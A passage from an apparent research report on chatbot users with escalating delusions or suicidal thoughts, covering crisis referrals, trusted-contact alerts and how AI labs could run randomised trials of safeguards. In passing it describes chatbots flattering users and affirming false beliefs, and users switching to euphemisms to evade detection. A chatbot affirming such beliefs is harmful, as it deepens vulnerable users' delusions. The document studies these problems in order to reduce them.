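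A Dutch trial of the same idea found no effect on immediate use of the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,222 people who had scored high on an online test for suicidal thoughts but did not expect to contact the national helpline. The researchers randomly assigned them either a message that addressed their own reason for not contacting it or general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given general advice. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to call later. Similarly, a review cited by Nepal and colleagues found that programmes to encourage help-seeking improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour.

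The trials might conflict because both Dutch groups had to say what was holding them back, while Koko's control group was never asked. Being asked may therefore have caused part of the effect in the Koko trial, a possibility that Jaroszewski and colleagues raise. The Dutch trial also counted immediate clicks, while Koko asked about use over several hours.

Page design may matter too. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, about a third did so when the last screen offered just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The trial's participants were study volunteers, so the comparison is rough, but a chatbot company could easily test the same layout.

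The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers 24 studies, but only three examined messages sent to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk. More research on such messages would help.

### After the call

Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk. The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* accepted studies without a comparison group, which can't show how many callers would have felt better anyway. Crisis lines also refer callers to mental health care, but according to *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014), only about half of the suicidal and other crisis callers whom the American helpline referred went on to use it.

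### Alerts and live transfers

Some newer designs contact another person directly, so less depends on the user. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the trusted-contact feature it had promised in February and described the process in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

1. The user names an adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
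3. Trained reviewers examine the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It includes no part of the chat.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can already receive alerts about signs of acute distress.

Little is known about how many people use the new feature. OpenAI told NPR the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), neither the reporter nor several other users had ever seen the feature mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see it either. The voice version of ChatGPT at first suggested the reporter was thinking of a different app. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University,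 told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate, but Koko's figures show why OpenAI needs human reviewers. In Koko's own tests, its software caught 64% of crisis posts and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users discuss suicidal plans or intent in a given week. If a detector as accurate as Koko's screened all users, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they can't recover the cases that the software misses. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes AI companies, adds that any such assessment is poor at predicting who will harm themselves.

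Review also takes away some of users' privacy, since strangers examine a conversation that users may have thought was private. An alert to parents can be more intrusive. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was distressed about being LGBTQ+ and had turned to a chatbot because they were not out to family or friends. A teenager in that position might have to explain an alert to the parents they were not out to, even if it quoted nothing from the conversation.

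A live transfer would connect the user to a human helper within the chat or call, without the user having to click and dial. California's Adam's Law allows for something similar when a child is in imminent danger. No published trial appears to have tested such transfers from a general-purpose chatbot, and users disagree about whether they want them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had used AI for emotional support, of whom 22% ranked an immediate handoff to a human first among their preferences and 25% ranked it last. People with more severe problems were less keen on crisis escalation. Most were already receiving care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others, which a transfer to a stranger might not solve.

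### Users who see no problem

Even in a suicidal crisis, many people lack some "insight", the clinical term for awareness that one is unwell. Everyone in the Dutch trial had severe suicidal thoughts and had chosen to take a test for them, but the most common reason for not calling, given by 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough.

A person who feels well and believes they have made a discovery is much less likely to seek help. Micky Small was looking forward to meeting her soulmate, and a crisis line would have offered nothing she wanted. Most referral systems would not have shown her the number anyway, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Varadarajan and colleagues warn that safety tests may be based on the assumption that users know they are in crisis and want clinical help.

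Jaroszewski and colleagues decided in advance not to challenge people who thought they were in no danger, although that belief was among the most common reasons users had given for ignoring referrals. They couldn't be sure these people were wrong, and feared that challenging them would seem irrelevant or dismissive. A chatbot faces the same difficulty with a user like Allan Brooks. If it had urged him to see a psychiatrist while he still believed in his mathematics, he might have taken this as a refusal to consider the work.

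One result from Koko is more hopeful. About 18% of the people it flagged said they were not in crisis, but of those who said this and answered the follow-up, 41% reported using a crisis service. Some may have denied being in crisis only because they feared a police visit, so they may have had more insight than they admitted. None of these trials referred people because of a false belief, and we don't know how many people would follow such a referral.

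### Experts and friends as an alternative

A user can accept a referral to an expert without accepting that they are unwell. Someone who thinks they have broken encryption usually wants recognition, so asking a mathematician to check the work fits their goal. Brooks tried to reach experts, but almost none replied, so a useful referral would have to lead to someone who has agreed to answer. A company could pay reviewers in the fields where users most often report breakthroughs, though nobody has tested this and it could be expensive.

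The chatbot could also use Koko's method and ask what is stopping the user from showing the idea to someone qualified. If the user fears that someone will steal the idea, for example, the chatbot could explain how to share one step of a proof without giving away the rest.

Expert review suits claims that someone can check. No specialist could have ruled on Small's past lives, but a friend could have asked who had met Aven, or gone with her to the beach. Friends can also come to share the belief, as Brooks's friend Louis did, so it matters how the user presents the idea. Google's panel for suicide-related searches offers a possible model. *Connect with people you trust* (Schneider and O'Connor, 2023) describes four ready-made texts that people who aren't ready to call a hotline can copy and send to someone close to them. The slides give no results. A chatbot could offer a text that asks a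 friend for criticism, such as "An AI tells me I've made a major discovery. What could be wrong with it?"

Extending alerts to cover escalating beliefs would be harder. Reviewers would have to decide whether a belief was false as well as whether it was dangerous, and they would see conversations from many novelists, religious believers and people with sound ideas. An alert about a belief would also reveal more about the user than an alert about self-harm. The user can remove a trusted contact at any time, and might well do so if the chatbot had encouraged them to distrust that person.

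An expert or a friend can't replace a doctor for someone who is manic or psychotic, whatever they conclude about the person's idea. The person may still recognise that they have barely slept for a week. A chatbot could suggest seeing a doctor about the lack of sleep, and the user can agree to that without giving up the belief.

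## How AI labs could test an intervention

Advice to see a doctor about lost sleep might get a deluded user to an appointment, or it might drive the user to another chatbot. An AI company could test this in three stages, first in scripted conversations, then with recruited volunteers, and finally in a randomised trial in its product. Each stage costs more than the last and exposes more people to risk, so the early ones should rule out interventions that aren't worth testing further.

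### What each stage can rule out

Scripted and replayed conversations can rule out a change to the chatbot's replies if the change fails to reduce affirmation of harmful beliefs, wears off within a few turns or makes the model dismiss users who are right. They can't test a banner or a break pop-up, because a simulated user has no real beliefs or sleep habits to change, so those tests have to start with volunteers.

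Companies already run scripted tests. In Anthropic's multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when people wanted relationship guidance. As models improve, the same test can show less benefit from an intervention. Aquilina and colleagues tried their extra steps only on weaker models because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were already close to the maximum score. Companies will need conversations that are both harder and new, because a fixed set of prompts stops being a good test once developers have trained on it, as Morrin points out.

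Scripted tests are also so cheap that researchers can keep running variations until an intervention appears to work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that they can try a vast number of combinations of prompts, models, randomness settings and ways of interpreting the answers, at almost no cost per attempt. It recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they start.

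A study of ordinary volunteers can rule out a message that upsets people or that fails even when paid participants are attentive. But a poor result is a weak reason to drop an intervention aimed at a problem those volunteers don't have. A late-night break may greatly help someone who has been awake for two nights, even if it does nothing for people who sleep well. At least some participants should therefore be people who have formed an unusual belief while talking with a chatbot. The researchers should have clinicians on call and turn away anyone who is acutely manic or psychotic. Morrin suggests that clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate transcripts. This could also provide participants for supervised experiments on, for example, different levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation.

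*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a schedule that a company could copy. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. For three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day and answered questions after each session and each week. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (d = 0.20), but they spent just as much time with other people and were no more certain of their views.

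Only a trial in the product can show whether an intervention works on real users who are free to ignore it. The gambling pop-ups failed under those conditions. Even a large trial can't rule out rare harms. If none of 3,200 users who see a message dies by suicide, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,070. When an event never occurs, dividing three by the number of people gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate. Companies therefore have to keep looking for harm after the trial ends.

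### Outcomes to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Users state their belief in their own words and rate their certainty from 0 to 100 | The question may itself change the answer |
| Readiness to consider being mistaken | Users say whether they could be wrong and what else could explain their evidence | People may give the answer that sounds reasonable |
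| Belief statements in later chats | Raters who don't know the user's group code a sample of messages | Users who leave the product write none |
| Contact with others | Users report time with people, satisfaction with it and whether anyone has checked the belief | Friends may come to share the belief |
| Sleep | A diary, a wearable device or the times of messages | A quiet night in one app doesn't prove that the user slept |
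| Harms | Users report distress, feeling pushed and moving to another chatbot, and researchers record crises | The people worst affected may not reply |

The company should name one main outcome in advance, and conviction in the belief after four weeks is a good choice. In the SlowMo trial, a promising result was hard to interpret because it was one of many secondary measures.

Some participants should hold true beliefs. Experts who don't know which group a user is in could sort the beliefs into true, false and impossible to check. If conviction falls as much for true beliefs as for false ones, the intervention has only made people less sure of their beliefs in general. To find out whether asking people to rate their conviction changes it, the lab could ask a random half of each group at the start and everyone at the end.

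Reports of harm are a reason to measure insight and sleep in a trial. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports and found loss of insight in 41%, lost sleep in 16% and compulsive use in 13%. Almost half of the reports came from someone other than the user, most often a close relative or partner. A trial could also ask each participant to name someone who may report changes, since a person without insight can't describe their own decline accurately. Morrin would also ask people after a conversation how agitated they feel and how strong their urge to continue is, which takes only seconds.

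Researchers can use later chats as evidence without giving users a questionnaire, but automated coding of those chats is too error-prone to use alone. Moore and colleagues had to revise their model's instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from real belief, and they recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages that people will then read. Users who move to another chatbot can also appear to have given up the belief because they no longer write about it in the chats being studied. The analysis should include everyone the company randomised, and researchers should try to contact those who left.

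### Follow-up after weeks

Some effects take weeks to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that put no emotional pressure on departing users. App users and the control group started with similar levels of positive mood, but the app users reported more at week four (d = 0.23), and the difference was larger at week six (d = 0.33). Other effects, such as those of the fact-checks, disappear within a week. A trial could therefore measure conviction the next day and after one week, four weeks and three months.

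The longer the follow-up, the more people drop out. Only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the missing people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed up users of the companion app Replika four weeks after the trial, but invited only those who had completed it. A trial of a safety message should also contact people who dropped out, because the message may be the reason they left.

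### Three ways to randomise

With user-level randomisation, the company assigns each person to a group once and keeps them there. Suppose software flags 6,400 users whose beliefs seem to be escalating. Whenever the belief comes up, half receive a reality check that answers their own reasons for it, and half receive the chatbot's usual replies. Four weeks later, the researchers compare how strongly the two groups hold their beliefs. This is the best design for measuring lasting changes in belief because the groups stay separate throughout.

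A micro-randomised trial randomises users again each time they are flagged. If software flags a user 20 times in a month, a virtual coin toss decides each time whether the chatbot suggests a break. The researchers compare the hour after a suggestion with the hour after no suggestion. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing between trial designs, gives a similar example for smoking. Participants report their urge to smoke and, unless they are driving, the app randomly sends a prompt or does nothing. The outcome is whether they smoke in the next three hours.

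This design suits questions about timing and wording. It can also test the parts of an intervention separately, as *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session, the system randomly assigned students to receive AI feedback or not, and to reflect on either the whole session or individual remarks. A chatbot company could likewise vary whether a message contains contrary evidence and whether the next reply starts a new conversation.

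A company also needs to know how often its flags will go off. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* sets out a plan for Wysa, a mental health chatbot. The plan begins with a four-week trial in two groups, partly to count how often the conditions for each prompt arise, followed by a 12-week micro-randomised trial. *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* plans a micro-randomised trial with people who have bipolar disorder, so researchers need not restrict the design to people at low risk of mania.

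In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the intervention, but in random order. A company that wants to switch off memory for flagged users could randomly divide their accounts into six blocks and switch one block every two weeks. On any date, it would compare the blocks that have changed with those still waiting. A news story about delusions or an update to the model would affect both groups. The comparison ends when the last block switches, after ten weeks, so this design can miss slower effects.

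Some services, such as a live transfer to a national helpline, have to start in a whole country at once. The company would then have to randomise the order in which countries get the service. Users in one country share a language, a health system and news, so a trial in ten countries could leave a lot of uncertainty even with a million users.

### Memory, habituation and false flags

A message can affect later conversations, because the user may remember it and the chatbot may save it and refer to it again. In a user-level trial, this carry-over is part of what the company wants to measure. But a micro-randomised trial compares moments with and without a message, and carry-over can affect both. If a reality check on Monday lowers a user's conviction for a week, that conviction will still be lower on Tuesday, even if the user is randomly assigned no message that day. The difference between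 the two kinds of moment will then understate the messages' combined effect.

The three-week study of sycophantic chatbots reset the chat history after every conversation. This stops the chatbot from carrying anything over into later conversations, but the user still can, and it makes the trial less like a product with memory. Labs could also assign some users to a group that never sees a message, and randomize whether messages appear only in the other group. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops a statistical method for estimating how repeated prompts affect a later outcome.

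That paper also describes possible habituation in a trial of suggestions to be physically active, where later suggestions had less effect. Some people may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompting, while others may have grown tired of the messages. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a protocol for a trial of three kinds of reminder, includes a plan to check whether each one loses its effect over time. A company testing a chatbot intervention should report the effect of the tenth message as well as the first, and include long-standing users who have already closed many pop-ups.

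The company must also keep the two groups' chatbots comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and watching for people in the control group who use other AI systems. If a security problem forces an update, the company should update both groups' chatbots on the same day and record the date.

Detector errors weaken a trial in two ways. First, they reduce the average effect by including people who aren't at risk. With the detector in the earlier worked example, only 39% of the people flagged would really show signs of psychosis or mania. If a message had an effect of 0.15 on them and none on anyone else, the average effect would be about 0.06. Second, the trial does not measure the message's effect on people the detector missed.

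Errors also matter when software measures the outcome. Suppose an intervention cuts renewed escalation from 10% to 8%, and the software catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The measured rate will fall from 17% to 15.6%. The software could even get the direction of the effect wrong. Users who learn which words trigger a pop-up may switch to euphemisms, so the software would detect fewer escalating beliefs even though only the wording had changed.

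### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give a trial an 80% chance of detecting a given effect if it exists, which is called the trial's power. Researchers also accept a 5% chance of detecting an effect when there is none. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that trials with too little power can waste the effort of participants and partner organisations.

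For an average score such as conviction, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.15, each arm needs about 700 participants. Ibrahim and colleagues planned their trial of sycophancy warnings around this number. If conviction has a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.15 is a fall of just under four points.

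For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the event's rates without and with the intervention. The next two examples both cut the rate by a fifth. The 0.07% figure is OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the 10% is invented.

| Who is in the trial | Change in the event's rate | People per arm | Expected events in the two arms |
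|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.07% to 0.056% | About 504,000 | 353 and 282 |
| Flagged users | 10% to 8% | About 3,200 | 321 and 257 |

The last column shows why the two trials differ so much in size. Most of the information a trial gives about a rare event comes from the people who experience it, and both trials need around 600 events in total. A trial that enrolls from all users needs a million people to reach that number.

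These sample sizes are minimums. With the faulty detector described above, the trial of conviction would need about 4,700 flagged users per arm instead of 700. The faulty outcome measure would raise the 3,200 figure to about 10,900. A year-long study that kept as few people as Zhang and colleagues did would need to start with about 1,900 per arm to finish with 700. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, which would add about 70% to any of these numbers.

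Labs can reduce the sample they need by measuring conviction before the intervention as well as after it. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the required sample roughly in half. Micro-randomised trials also need fewer participants because each person provides many comparisons. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* notes that a trial of a daily reminder would randomise each person over 100 times in four months. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a method for calculating the sample size when a trial compares several messages on a yes-or-no outcome.

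### What academics and labs can each do

Academics can afford the trial with 700 people per arm. Paying 1,400 people for three hours each over four weeks would cost about $50,000 at the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, excluding staff costs and recruitment fees. Academics can also make volunteer studies more realistic by building their own chatbot service, as Velez and colleagues did, or by randomising pop-ups through a browser extension like the one Elangovan and colleagues used.

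Finding thousands of people whose harmful beliefs are currently escalating is much harder. If software flagged 0.07% of users, a company would have to screen about nine million people to find 6,400 for a trial. OpenAI could do this easily. Small companion apps have too few users, although several might pool their results. Only the company can change the product's memory or replies for a random half of its users, so the large trials depend on the labs, either alone or with outside researchers. OpenAI and a university have run a randomised study together, the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, though it did not test a safeguard against false beliefs.

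The grants that labs have announced since then mostly suit smaller projects. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. The application page (OpenAI, 2025) limited each project to between $5,000 and $100,000 and listed papers, datasets and sample conversations as examples of useful results. A grant of that size could pay for a trial with volunteers but not for one on rare events, because even at $1 a person, the million-person trial would cost ten times the largest grant.

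OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers more money, with $5 million in total and up to $1 million a project. It covers people aged 13 to 17 and includes research that evaluates safeguards and product interventions. Anthropic has a $5 million programme for independent teams who build open-source tests of how AI affects wellbeing. The programme also provides access to models and technical help, but it funds evaluations of models, not trials with users. None of these announcements offers researchers the chance to randomly assign a safeguard to users of the company's product.

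Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that gave teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, some access to data about real use. Each team designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only grouped results. Because the studies were observational, they can't show a safeguard's effects. The pilot's contract is still a useful model for a trial because it let Anthropic review the findings only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude.

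### Consent and safeguards

Accepting general terms of service might be enough consent for comparing two wordings of a break pop-up, but not for asking users about their delusions or linking their chats to medical records. A person who is acutely psychotic may also be unable to give valid consent, so a company could invite all adult users to enroll in advance, while most are well, and let them withdraw at any time. Someone who already believes the company is watching them will probably refuse, so the results may not apply to the most suspicious users.

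A full explanation at the start could spoil the trial, because people who know that a message is meant to weaken a belief may defend that belief. Researchers can describe the purpose in general terms and explain the rest afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants at the end that the chatbot had taken their side because of the experiment and that its replies were not a real judgment of their conduct. In the Replika trial, researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to collect chats, so that people would talk naturally. Both approaches work only if people can refuse or withdraw their data once they learn what they weren't told.

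No trial should withhold a crisis referral or a notice that the law requires. Withholding an additional intervention is easier to justify when experts don't know whether it helps. A break pop-up, for example, could help one user get a night's sleep and make another feel abandoned. Releasing it to everyone without a control group would also expose users to uncertain effects, and nobody could learn much about them.

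If withholding a safeguard seems wrong, the company can give everyone some help by comparing two active designs, such as a fixed reality check and one that responds to the user's own reasons. But two working designs are likely to differ less from each other than either would from no intervention, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An effect of 0.075 would need about 2,800 people per arm. If the two groups do equally well, the company also can't tell whether both designs worked or neither did.

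Flagging people for a trial carries risks. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise users or lead to the wrong intervention or an account restriction. The labelling software could also help a company exploit vulnerable people to keep them talking. Mehta and colleagues want human review, a way for users to contest decisions, and checks on whether errors affect some groups more than others. In a trial, a reviewer who sees someone in immediate danger must act, whichever trial group the person is in.

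The company should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. The rules should require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. If a team checks the results five times and stops as soon as they look significant, chance alone will produce a false success about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Using a stricter threshold for the early checks prevents this increase.

An independent board of clinicians and statisticians should see the results for each group while the trial is running and have the power to stop it. The company's staff should not have that role, because they may want a safeguard to succeed or hesitate to stop a trial that has cost a lot. The board should also include people who have experienced escalating harmful beliefs themselves, who may notice harms the others would miss.

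### Publishing results and sharing adverse events

Moore and colleagues call on companies to publish safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues, whatever the outcome. If five companies test similar pop-ups and only the one with a good result publishes, legislators won't see the four failures and may require a message that doesn't work. Even published effects tend to shrink when researchers repeat the study. In the social and behavioural sciences, repeat studies typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

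Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the data to include borderline cases, in which use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Without these cases, researchers can't tell which warning signs usually aren't followed by harm.

Health records could show outcomes that chats don't. Morrin proposes linking donated transcripts to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm, with the patient's consent. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for psychosis linked to AI. They found that it was rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A trial with hospital admission as its main outcome would therefore need to be very large.

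Privacy makes it very hard to share the chats themselves. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues released stretches of up to 20 messages after eight people had checked them for identifying details. They withheld the longer histories because they could not reliably remove such details. Grouped results protect people better but hide mistakes. Anthropic's outside researchers could not read the conversations behind their figures, so they struggled to notice when Claude had put conversations into misleading categories. A trial can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing the totals for each group and letting a few auditors check them against the chats in a secure setting.

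Companies also have legal reasons to keep results private. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing harms that included delusions and suicide. A trial showing that a safeguard had failed, or that the company had identified people in danger, could become evidence in such a case, so companies may avoid running trials at all. A legislature could counter this by requiring trials of the safeguards it mandates and by limiting how plaintiffs can use results from trials that followed an approved plan. This protection should not cover a company that found a serious harm and left the product unchanged.

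Commercial interests are harder to separate from safety. Rivals could learn from detailed results how many people use a product and for how long, or users could learn how to evade a safeguard. In its pilot, Anthropic changed or removed categories that described ways around its protections. This affected less than 5% of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers require every funded team to send OpenAI a final report but only encourage publication. OpenAI could therefore learn that a safeguard had failed without parents or regulators finding out until later, if at all.
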